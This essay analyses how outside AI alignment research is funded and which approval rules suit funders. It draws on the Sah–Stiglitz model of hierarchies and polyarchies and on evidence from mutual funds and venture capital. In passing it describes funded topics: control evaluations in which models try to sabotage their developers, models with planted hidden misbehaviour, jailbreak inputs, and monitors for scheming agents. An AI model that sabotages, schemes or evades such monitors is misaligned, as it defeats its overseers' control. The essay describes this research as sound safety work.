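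This is believable for the first round. If reviewers had already assessed the proposals, extra money would let AISI go further down its list without changing the order. Sixty grants from a £27 million fund average at most £450,000 each, so OpenAI's share would pay for about a dozen. OpenAI did affect how many agendas AISI could support. It can also look at the results before deciding whether to give again, and this weaker kind of influence might still affect AISI.

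In support of the gift, OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI also accepts that today's dominant methods might not scale as it expects. If they don't, it argues, the field will need outsiders who have been doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work".

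Research is uncorrelated in this sense if it would not fail for the same reasons as the companies' own research. Suppose OpenAI's methods all assume that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. If the assumption is false, a second team that relies on it will fail too, however talented the team is. A theorem that doesn't need the assumption would still hold. An agenda can therefore be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed than the one the companies prefer, provided it might work when theirs doesn't.

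This is a good argument for funding the two mathematicians, though the company making it probably wouldn't employ them. Glaese, who can turn down alignment proposals inside OpenAI, made a similar point about the gift when she said that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to Computer Weekly. But the argument only justifies paying for outside research in general. Whether the grants fund uncorrelated work depends on AISI's reviewers, who may share some of the companies' assumptions.

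### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has made grants for alignment research through public calls for proposals and direct talks with organisations.

For its 2025 call on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy published *TAIS RFP*, a guide to 21 research areas. It starred its favourite areas and used a dagger to mark those where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and, ideally, pick a starred one.

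The starred areas included control evaluations, which test whether a safety system would still work if the AI models in it were trying to sabotage their developers. One team designs the safeguards, while another makes the models misbehave and tries to cause harm before anyone stops them. Other starred areas were inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules, models in which researchers have planted hidden misbehaviour, and new ways of preventing a model's worst behaviour. All of these involve experiments on language models.

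The guide set detailed requirements as well as naming topics. For example, applicants who wanted to study rule-breaking had to look for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings did not count, because the funder expected better models to make fewer of them. Such detail saves time for applicants who share the funder's view of the problem, but others must argue against the guide in their application or change their project to fit it.

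When a funder publishes a list of the topics it favours, it also affects decisions it never sees. If a researcher reads that her topic faces a high bar and applies with a different one, the funder has no record of her original idea. Counting successful and unsuccessful applications would therefore understate how much the funder had shaped the field.

Coefficient awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation previously called Sequent, for alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with AI systems doing part of the theoretical work. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant, while AISI took about seven months from the launch of its fund to its first grants. Resolution's grant is more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

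Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. As Resolution describes these conditions, it could meet them by recruiting good people and giving them useful experiments to run, even if nobody had yet proved anything important. That may be sensible for theory, where a year without a theorem is weak evidence of failure, but it means Coefficient has to judge the research itself by other means.

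Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its approach works. Until then, the whole agenda could be at risk if Coefficient changes its mind, though a commitment of this size gives the researchers some time to find other support.

The grant also shows that Coefficient will fund work outside its published favourites. A theorist with a large plan and a strong team may do better by asking for a conversation than by waiting for a suitable call for proposals. This favours people who already know the staff or whose reputation gets them a meeting, and the two mathematicians may have neither advantage.

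Coefficient also funds other large groups. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it gave Redwood Research $36 million. It also gives money to organisations that distribute it to others. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme for academics and independent researchers that runs on $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, considers only people nominated by established experts because it lacks the staff to assess open applications. Resolution will also spend a small part of its grant on other people's alignment research.

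Regranting gives researchers more people to ask for funding. FAR.AI's staff might support someone whom Coefficient's staff had overlooked or turned down. But the money would still stop if Coefficient withdrew from the field, because regranting doesn't add an independent source of funds.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. Its procedure is the clearest example of a polyarchy among these funders, because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded.

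SFF calls its grantmaking method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Several evaluators, known as recommenders, read the applications. For each application, a recommender draws up a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. The first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the group badly needs, while the fifth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software then uses these estimates to simulate how the money would be spent if he delegated it in different ways.

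A simplified example shows how this differs from taking an average. Three recommenders control $300,000 each. One values each dollar of the $200,000 a theory group has asked for at 10 points, and the other two value it at zero. All three value a dollar for an evaluation group at 6 points, and that group could use the whole $900,000. The theory group averages 3.3 points and the evaluation group 6, so a panel that ranked by averages would give theory nothing. If each recommender spends their own share, the one who values theory gives that group its full $200,000 and the evaluation group the remaining $100,000, even though the other two see no value in funding theory.

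The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* that its system is deliberately designed to generally favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that excite everyone. Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation, but this doesn't block it. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which was still recommended for $667,000.

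The 2025 round had twelve recommenders. Six were in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind. Recommendations totaled $34.33 million, of which $3.58 million came from an artificial thirteenth recommender that SFF created by averaging everyone's estimates.

Because SFF published the amounts by track, outsiders can see how much a grant depended on one group of evaluators. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which supports alignment research from other disciplines, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. The Freedom Track contributed $1,002,000 of it, the Main Track $12,000, and the artificial average nothing. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, got $211,000 of its $220,000 from the Freedom Track. The average recommender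 may have given little in such cases because others had already met the need, so a zero doesn't prove a low opinion. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the Freedom Track's three members supported either group.

Several small theory groups were recommended for funding: $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on the mathematics of learning agents, $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. The mathematicians' request for £200,000, about $268,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, would have looked ordinary among these.

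Some of the money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Nearly all of PIBBSS's recommendation, $994,000, was a matching pledge, with one dollar from Tallinn for each dollar from another donor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of whose leaders were Main Track recommenders, had $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 in matching pledges. SFF hopes that matching will bring in more donors, but it also means that recipients must persuade someone outside the process, as well as a recommender, to receive the matched money.

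Applicants must also pass a screening step before the recommenders see their proposals. Usually, people whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve an early "speculation grant" that guarantees entry to the round. A recommender can add an application directly but rarely does. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure covers only proposals that reached the recommenders, so it doesn't show how many the Speculators refused.

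Tallinn makes the final decisions. He sets how much weight each recommender gets, can adjust the final amounts, and may fund projects that the process did not endorse. So although SFF is a polyarchy among its recommenders, it depends on a single donor. In practice, he seems to have given the recommenders' enthusiasm a lot of weight. The Freedom Track recommended almost $14 million in 2025, when SFF had expected it to recommend between $2 million and $4 million.

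For 2026, SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, including $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track. Part of the total is for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The recommenders change with each round, so a group that was turned down in 2025 could apply again and be assessed by different people. A round takes six to eight months, but speculation grants usually arrive within a month of approval.

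SFF's totals cover more than alignment research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally based on the recipients' websites, classified 86% of the 2025 money as going to AI. But the AI recipients included policy institutes, forecasters and a centre for journalists, and only some of the AI recipients do technical work.

### Schemes that companies run or pay for

AI companies also fund outside research through their own schemes. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum.

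The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on ways of testing frontier models. The fund later invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. More than 100 groups applied, and 11 shared over $5 million. Apollo Research, for instance, received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users.

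In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, an outside body that oversaw the fund's grants, announced that it was closing, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports the change and says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. It mentions a rigorous review process but doesn't name the reviewers or explain who makes the final choice. The new restriction probably affects the two mathematicians more than the change of manager does, since their project is neither narrowly scoped nor aimed at an urgent bottleneck.

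In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models. The credits were for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The suggested topics, which the company said were not exhaustive, included safeguards that survive further training and the ways in which training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more broadly. Credits are useful to a university group that has a student ready to run the experiments, but they don't cover living expenses, and they don't help the mathematicians, who have no models to train.

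Fellowships fund individual researchers rather than specific projects. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Six months is enough time for a pilot study but rarely for a whole research agenda. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) compares the fellowship with Anthropic's fellows programme, which offers funding, mentoring and computing power and usually leads to public output.

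A fellowship can still get an agenda started. Unlike the contractor with the detector idea, a fellow gets time to test the agenda and mentors who might later argue for it inside the company. This helps most if the topic already interests the company. The staff who choose the fellows are unlikely to think better of an agenda that the company's managers consider pointless.

### The OpenAI Foundation

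The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder than any of these. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relaying a New York Times report on a tax filing, values the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Most of this is its stake in OpenAI rather than cash. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, but by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

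Those sums cover medicine, employment and other causes as well as AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's programme on "AI resilience". In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), he wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Its four initial areas were biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The model safety work includes alignment science, independent evaluation, and public infrastructure for checking that models are safe to use.

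Zaremba gave no separate figure for alignment research, which would get only part of the money for model safety. Model safety would get about $32 million if the foundation split the $130 million equally four ways, but nothing indicates that it did. He also wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, whereas the foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle", so alignment may not get most of the money.

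Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) found that the non-profit gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, before its expansion. This included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning very capable systems, and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund. The foundation has since promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience over an unspecified number of years. If 1% of that went to alignment research, it would come to $250 million, well above the grant to Resolution. The 1% share is hypothetical, and Zaremba's essay doesn't explain how researchers could apply or who would judge their proposals.

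### How many funders could say yes alone

The mathematicians' chances of getting funded depend on how many of these funders could pay for the whole project without anyone else's agreement. The table compares their request with the $50 million that a theory agenda needs, which is enough for a sizeable institute.

| Funder | Theory agenda needing £200,000 | Theory agenda needing $50 million |
|---|---|---|
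| Alignment Project | Yes, well within its usual range | No, the whole fund is worth about $36 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Yes | Yes, Resolution's base grant is more than twice as large |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn's money | Yes, it recommended similar amounts for theory in 2025 | Unlikely, its largest recommendation in 2025 was about $2 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Possibly, but it has not described a way to apply | Possibly, it has the money but no known grant of this kind |
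| FAR.AI and Resolution, as regranters | Possibly, with money from Coefficient | No |
| AI Safety Fund | Unlikely, given its narrow scope | No |
| Thinking Machines' credits and company fellowships | No | No |

At least three funders could each approve the small agenda on their own, but only Coefficient has shown that it would approve the large one. Counting the OpenAI Foundation raises the totals to four funders for the small agenda and two for the large one. Both totals could be higher, because Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that contributes to several of the schemes above, might pay for a small project directly, and a government research agency could decide to support a large one.

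Two of the three funders for the small agenda, the Alignment Project and SFF, accept applications for their main rounds only at certain times. SFF also requires independent researchers to find a charity to receive the money for them. Still, if one funder refuses the mathematicians, they can improve the proposal and try another, though the next funder may not judge it differently.

The founders of the $50 million institute have far fewer options if Coefficient turns them down. They could try to combine smaller grants, but a grant at the Alignment Project's typical maximum and one equal to SFF's largest in 2025 would together provide less than $4 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient. SFF's 2025 recommendation for FAR.AI was only $919,000, most of it a matching pledge. FAR.AI has not published each funder's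 share, so it is unclear whether having several funders would let it manage without its largest donor.

An agenda may therefore become more dependent on one funder as it succeeds. The mathematicians could start with a grant from any of three funders, but if their results justified a large institute, they would probably need Coefficient or the OpenAI Foundation. Researchers can't do much about this through careful planning, because too few funders can make large grants.

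More donors may appear if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and some shareholders give away part of their gains. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depends on both companies going public and covers giving to every cause. A small fraction would be enough to fund many more institutes like Resolution, but the new donors would have made their fortunes from the companies whose methods those institutes might challenge.

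## How many approvals an agenda should need

The two mathematicians need approval from only one funder, and at least three could give it. The researcher with the detector needed several approvals, and one refusal was enough to spoil her project. Whether an agenda should need approval from one evaluator or all of them depends on how often evaluators are wrong and which of their mistakes do more harm. Two economists worked out this relationship exactly, under assumptions that only partly hold for alignment funding.

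### The Sah–Stiglitz model

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared whole economies, treating the market as a polyarchy and central planning as a hierarchy. In a market, a second firm may take up an idea that the first turned down, whereas an idea that a single state agency rejects stays unused. Sah and Stiglitz published the analysis in a journal in 1986 and extended it to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

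In Sah and Stiglitz's model, every evaluator makes mistakes but is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. Evaluators are equally able, and their errors are independent, so one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. They also share an objective, so they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. They tell each other only whether they approve. Sah and Stiglitz defended this last assumption by pointing out that people can't pass on everything they know about a project, or can do so only with great difficulty. Independence and a shared objective are harder to defend for alignment funders, because many of them read the same papers and some have a product to sell.

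Suppose each evaluator independently approves a proposal with probability p. In a hierarchy of n evaluators, all of them must approve, so the proposal passes with probability pⁿ. A polyarchy rejects it only if all n evaluators do, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With two evaluators, the hierarchy passes the proposal with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p). This is also the probability that the evaluators disagree, since either may say yes while the other says no, and each of those outcomes has probability p(1 − p). The two structures give different answers only when the evaluators disagree, in which case the polyarchy funds the proposal and the hierarchy doesn't.

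*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) sets out a simple rule for choosing between polyarchy, where one approval is enough to fund a proposal, and hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve it. Polyarchy is better if the proposals reviewers disagree about are worth funding on average; otherwise, hierarchy is better.

The choice of structure matters most for proposals that divide opinion. If each evaluator has a 50% chance of approving a proposal, it has a 25% chance of passing a two-step hierarchy and a 75% chance of passing a two-member polyarchy. If each evaluator has a 95% chance of approving it, those chances rise to 90% and almost 100%. Long hierarchies often reject even popular ideas. An agenda that each evaluator has a 70% chance of approving gets through three steps 34% of the time and five steps 17% of the time.

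### A hundred proposals

Suppose funders are considering 100 alignment agendas, of which 10 are good and 90 are bad. Funding a bad agenda loses 1 and funding a good one brings a net gain of V, so V is the gain from a success relative to the loss from a failure. An evaluator approves a good agenda with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

A two-step hierarchy then passes 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 good agendas and 90 × 0.3² = 8.1 bad ones on average. A committee that needs two approvals out of three passes a good agenda if all three members approve (probability 0.343) or exactly two do (0.441), so it passes an average of 7.84 of the 10 good agendas. The table gives the results for these and other rules.

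| Rule | Good agendas funded | Bad agendas funded | Net value at V = 20 | Net value at V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 7 | 27 | 113 | 8 |
| Hierarchy of two | 4.9 | 8.1 | 89.9 | 16.4 |
| Polyarchy of two | 9.1 | 45.9 | 136.1 | −0.4 |
| Hierarchy of three | 3.43 | 2.43 | 66.2 | 14.7 |
| Committee, two of three | 7.84 | 19.44 | 137.4 | 19.8 |
| Polyarchy of three | 9.73 | 59.13 | 135.5 | −10.5 |

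At V = 20, the two-member polyarchy does far better than the two-step hierarchy because it misses fewer than one good agenda in ten, and each good agenda makes up for twenty failures. At V = 5, the polyarchy's losses slightly exceed its gains, while the hierarchy does well.

Two evaluators disagree about 42% of the good agendas and 42% of the bad ones, or about 4.2 good and 37.8 bad. Funding all these disputed agendas adds 4.2V − 37.8, which is positive when V exceeds 9. The threshold is 9 because there are nine bad agendas for every good one. The evaluators are as likely to reject a good agenda as to accept a bad one, so a yes and a no cancel out. A disputed agenda is therefore as likely to be good as one that nobody has read.

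The two-of-three committee has the highest net value in both columns. Its third evaluator gives it an advantage over the two-person structures, but it also has a higher net value than the three-person hierarchy and polyarchy.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) implies that a funder should require the smallest number of approvals at which an agenda has a positive expected value. For example, if one agenda in ten is good, the odds that an agenda is good start at 1 to 9. If three reviewers independently approve 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, each yes multiplies those odds by 7/3 and each no multiplies them by 3/7. One yes and two noes lower the odds to 1 to 21, two yeses and a no raise them to about 1 to 3.9, and three yeses make the agenda slightly more likely than not to be good.

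With three evaluators, one approval should be enough if V is above 21, two if V is between 3.9 and 21, and all three if it is lower. The committee does best in both columns because 5 and 20 are both in the middle range. If a successful agenda were worth thirty failures, the polyarchy of three would do better than the committee.

Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that a committee should require more approvals when the set of proposals is worse. Majority rule is best in the special case where evaluators are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, and funding every proposal would just break even. When the two errors are equally likely, a committee that gains two members should usually require one more approval.

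### What another opinion costs

The net values in the table don't account for the effort of reading proposals. In a hierarchy, the second evaluator sees only the agendas the first has approved, so the two make about 134 evaluations of the 100 agendas. In a polyarchy, the second evaluator sees only the agendas the first has turned down, which brings the total to 166. All three committee members read every agenda, so they make 300 evaluations.

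These differences can change which structure does best. At V = 20 the committee leads the two-member polyarchy by only about 1.3 and needs 134 more evaluations. That lead disappears if an evaluation costs more than about 1% of what a failed agenda costs. If a failed agenda wastes £500,000, the limit is roughly £4,700 per evaluation, and a careful review by a senior researcher could cost nearly that much. At V = 5 the limit is about twice as high, and above it the two-step hierarchy does better than the committee.

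Sah and Stiglitz emphasised the resources that evaluation takes because, without that constraint, an organisation with enough evaluators and a suitable rule could screen proposals almost perfectly, however fallible each evaluator was. Doing so would also take a great deal of time. Members of a committee can read a proposal simultaneously, but in a hierarchy each evaluator waits for the one below, so accepted projects are delayed the most because they have to pass every level. This delay matters to an alignment agenda if its results are needed before a particular model is ready.

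Some organisations combine the structures. Suppose two funders each have two internal stages, and an agenda needs approval from only one funder. In the example, this arrangement funds about 7.4 good agendas and 15.5 bad ones, which is better on both counts than a single evaluator. Its net value is 21.5 at V = 5, higher than that of any rule in the table, and 132.5 at V = 20. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compared such a polyarchy of hierarchies to a market economy. It also describes the outside funders of alignment research fairly well, since an applicant who fails at any stage of the Alignment Project can still go to Coefficient Giving.

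A head of research might hope to get the benefits of a polyarchy by letting senior scientists start projects while keeping the right to stop them. Sah and Stiglitz thought this would rarely work. Someone with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when a project goes wrong, and must collect the information needed to recognize when that happens. In practice, the scientists would have to satisfy a second evaluator. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that a hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy only if its leaders firmly commit not to intervene.

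### A fixed budget

So far, every agenda that passed has been funded. The two-member polyarchy passes 55 agendas, the committee about 27 and the two-step hierarchy 13. Now suppose all agendas cost the same and the budget covers only ten.

If the funder picks ten agendas at random from those that passed, the polyarchy's ten contain about 1.7 good agendas, the committee's 2.9 and the hierarchy's 3.8. At V = 20, the net values are roughly 25, 50 and 69. The hierarchy came last of the three when money was unlimited but now comes first, because a bad agenda does more harm when it can take the place of a good one.

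A lottery is a poor way to choose. If both members of the polyarchy read every proposal, they could start with the agendas that both approved. But there would be about 13 of those, as many as the hierarchy passes, and approval alone doesn't show which of them are better. The funder also needs to know which approved agendas the evaluators like best.

Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated choices of this kind. In their main case three evaluators choose 10 or 30 of 100 projects. Each project has a true quality between −5 and 5 and belongs to some field of knowledge, and an evaluator judges it less accurately the further the field lies from her own expertise. The simulations compared five ways of choosing:

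- One generalist judges every project.
- The evaluator closest to each project's field judges it alone.
- All three vote yes or no, and the projects with the most votes win.
- All three score every project, and the highest averages win.
- All three rank the projects, and those with the best total rank win. Voting theorists call this a Borda count.

Voting did badly when the budget was tight. When the three evaluators had the same expertise, about 31 projects received all three votes, so an organisation with money for only ten had to choose among them at random. Ranking did best when the evaluators' expertise was similar. With identical expertise and money for ten projects, it selected the best project in about 63% of runs, compared with 58% for averaging.

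Ranking has the advantage because it limits the damage from one evaluator's large mistake. In an example from the paper, two evaluators score the best of three projects at 7.1 and 4.4, but the third mistakenly gives it −11.7. The project's average falls just below zero, and a mediocre project wins. With ranking, the third evaluator can at worst put the best project last, and it still comes first overall.

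Ranking was not always the best method. Leaving each project to the closest expert beat ranking when the evaluators covered a wide enough range of fields and the organisation knew whom to ask. With ten places to fill, the expert no longer had a clear advantage once about 13% of projects went to the wrong person. Averaging beat ranking in groups of more than about ten, and it did better against ranking when each evaluator read only ten of the proposals. A funder with 800 applications can't ask anyone to rank them all, so the result for small batches is probably the relevant one for a first screening.

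Böttcher and Klingebiel add that ranking leaves evaluators little room to game the outcome, but this seems too generous to ranking. An evaluator who wants her favourite to win can rank its closest rival last out of 100, which takes up to 98 points from the rival and none from her favourite. The evaluators in their simulations are all honest, so the results don't test the claim.

A more serious limit for alignment is that project quality in the simulations never exceeds 5, so the best project is worth only about twice an average good one. Discounting an extreme opinion does little harm in that case. But if one agenda in a hundred might be worth more than all the others combined, the evaluator with the extreme opinion may be the only one who has noticed it. In the earlier example, the theory group convinced one of SFF's three recommenders. Under a Borda count, it would have lost to the evaluation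 group by two votes to one.

### Research that could do harm

In the example, a bad agenda wastes the funder's money and hurts nobody else. Some alignment research is riskier because an attacker could use the same methods. For instance, a team may plant hidden misbehaviour in a model to study it, or look for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. A single funder who wrongly approves such a project puts everyone at risk.

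Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects all the others. They argue that even if everyone means well, the step will be taken more often than it should be if each person follows their own judgement, because the person who most overestimates its benefits can act alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, opens with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

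Suppose five funders consider a project that is too dangerous to fund, and each wrongly approves it with probability 0.1. All five turn it down with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it goes ahead 41% of the time. With ten funders it goes ahead 65% of the time. This is the polyarchy formula applied to a case where a false acceptance can be far worse than a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1985 that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decision affects the projects of others.

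Giving all five funders a veto would almost eliminate the danger, since the chance that all of them wrongly approve is one in 100,000. But a safe and useful project that each would approve with probability 0.7 would then succeed only 17% of the time. Requiring fewer approvals gives a much better bargain:

| Approvals needed from five funders | Dangerous project goes ahead | Useful project goes ahead |
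|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.8% |
| Two | 8% | 97% |
| Three | 0.9% | 84% |
| Five | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring a second approval removes four-fifths of the risk and blocks hardly any useful research. These figures hold only if the funders err independently. If they share a blind spot, the risk is higher than shown in every row but the first.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. To bring the overall risk down to 10% without a vote, each of the five funders would have to cut her own error rate from 10% to about 2%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, disputes the principle and stresses that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not support it.

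The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to research in general, where lone supporters have often been right. It is weaker for a new kind of hazard, where there is little history to learn from. The risk also depends on the step being approved. A funder can usually stop work inside a secure laboratory if others object, but nobody can take back a published method of attack. The funder could therefore let one evaluator approve the research and require several approvals for publication.

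### Evidence from mutual funds

Testing the model requires a record of rejected projects and how they would have done. American mutual funds provide such a record because they must report their holdings every quarter, so anyone can see which stocks a fund could have bought but didn't, and what happened to their prices.

In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) tested the model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 funds, which he describes as the first large test of it. He used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into three groups: those with one manager, those whose managers each ran a part of the portfolio alone, and those whose managers decided unanimously. A research assistant repeated the sorting and agreed in 96% of cases.

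Csaszar counted a false acceptance when a fund bought a stock that did worse than the average of those it could have bought, and a false rejection when it passed over one that did at least as well as that average. Some funds have a much harder set of stocks to choose from than others, so he compared each fund's record with repeated random draws from the stocks available to it.

The results matched all three predictions. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, and made fewer false acceptances (buying losers) but more false rejections (missing winners). Stock prices are close to unpredictable, so Csaszar expects larger effects where judgement matters more. He also found that a fund's structure could change its mix of errors without affecting its financial return.

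The study has some weak points. When Morningstar named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they decided unanimously. He had too few funds with rules between one approval and unanimity to study them, so his results don't cover committees that need two approvals out of three. Managers also choose where to work, and cautious people may prefer funds that require agreement.

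Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes a later study in which Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia found higher annual performance in teams with more equal decision-making. This finding is about who has influence and doesn't settle how many people should have to agree. An equal team may require everyone's consent, while a team with a dominant manager may need only hers.

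### Evidence from venture capital

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, face a problem more like an alignment funder's. Most of their investments fail and a few pay for the rest. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) documents how partners vote at prominent American firms. At a "substantial share" of the firms, one partner who champions a company can get an investment approved at the earliest stages, even if the other partners are less keen. The same firms require a majority or unanimity for later-stage investments.

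The firms told the researchers they wanted to "catch outliers". *Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues), the version accepted by a journal, explains how the rule could do this. Each partner learns about a different side of a company, such as its technology or its market. An outstanding company may be superb in one respect and flawed in others, so one partner is thrilled and the rest see problems. The explanation depends on the distribution of values having a heavy enough tail, meaning that a few companies are worth vastly more than the others. In the example of the 100 agendas, this corresponds to a V above 21, where one yes out of three is enough.

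This is good evidence that experienced investors think the one-champion rule suits early bets, but weaker evidence that they are right, since a firm could follow the rule out of habit or to keep its partners happy. Gius comes closer to measuring outcomes. In data from 67 venture competitions, he found that disagreement among the judges helped predict a start-up's success. He found no support for the rival explanation that judges disagree more about risky ventures. If the same were true of alignment agendas, a disputed proposal would be a better bet than it is in the simple model, where a yes and a no cancel out.

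The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson had missed many companies that later succeeded and blamed its demand for broad agreement, so it allowed a single committee member's vote to trigger an investment. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses this case to introduce a warning that a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect.

Sah had given one reason to expect this. When an evaluator's yes is final, nobody checks it for mistakes, and others have already rejected some of the proposals she sees. In the example, the second member of the polyarchy receives 66 rejected agendas, only three of them good, so it would be sensible for her to become stricter. If both members became strict enough to approve good agendas with probability 0.5 and bad ones with probability 0.15, they would fund about 32 agendas instead of 55. If a company lets any senior scientist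 start a project, its scientists may therefore start fewer than it hoped.

### What carries over to alignment

Extra vetoes should shift the errors in the same direction in alignment funding, since this follows from the arithmetic and Csaszar found it in practice. The best number of approvals is much harder to transfer because it depends on V and the evaluators' accuracy, and alignment funders know neither.

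Funders of alignment research rarely learn whether they were right, so they can't calculate their error rates and have little chance to reduce them. A method that works may prevent a failure that nobody then observes, and one that seems to work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. By comparison, a mutual fund learns within a quarter whether a stock did well, and a venture firm learns within some years whether an investment did.

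Suppose the evaluators are much less accurate, approving good agendas with probability 0.55 and bad ones with probability 0.45. At V = 20, net value falls to 42 for the two-step hierarchy, 77 for the two-of-three committee and 97 for the two-member polyarchy. Funding all 100 agendas without reading any would yield 110. At V = 5, all three structures lose money, and the best policy is to fund nothing. When evaluators can barely tell good agendas from bad ones, the voting rule matters less than the guess about what a success would be worth.

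That guess depends on how hard the funder thinks alignment is, so two funders who agree on the mathematics could still recommend opposite rules. Someone who trusts current training methods may want several people to approve an unusual theory agenda, while someone who expects those methods to fail may value the agenda at hundreds of times its cost and accept one person's approval.

Unfamiliar ideas have a further disadvantage in a long hierarchy. Sah suggests that evaluators may reject even very good projects if they have nothing similar to compare them with. Among the major office-equipment companies, only Xerox saw an attractive market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options before one of them reversed its decision, and the paper became a foundation of modern finance. Sah was particularly worried about firms that split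 an evaluation by function and give each department a veto. The researcher with the detector faced this arrangement when separate groups decided on her staff, her chips and her access to the model. Sah's examples are all famous successes, however, and unfamiliar ideas that deserved rejection are rarely remembered.

Sah also thought that inventors stop producing the kinds of ideas that an economy almost always rejects. A company that adds vetoes may therefore see fewer unusual proposals after a few years and conclude that it isn't missing much.

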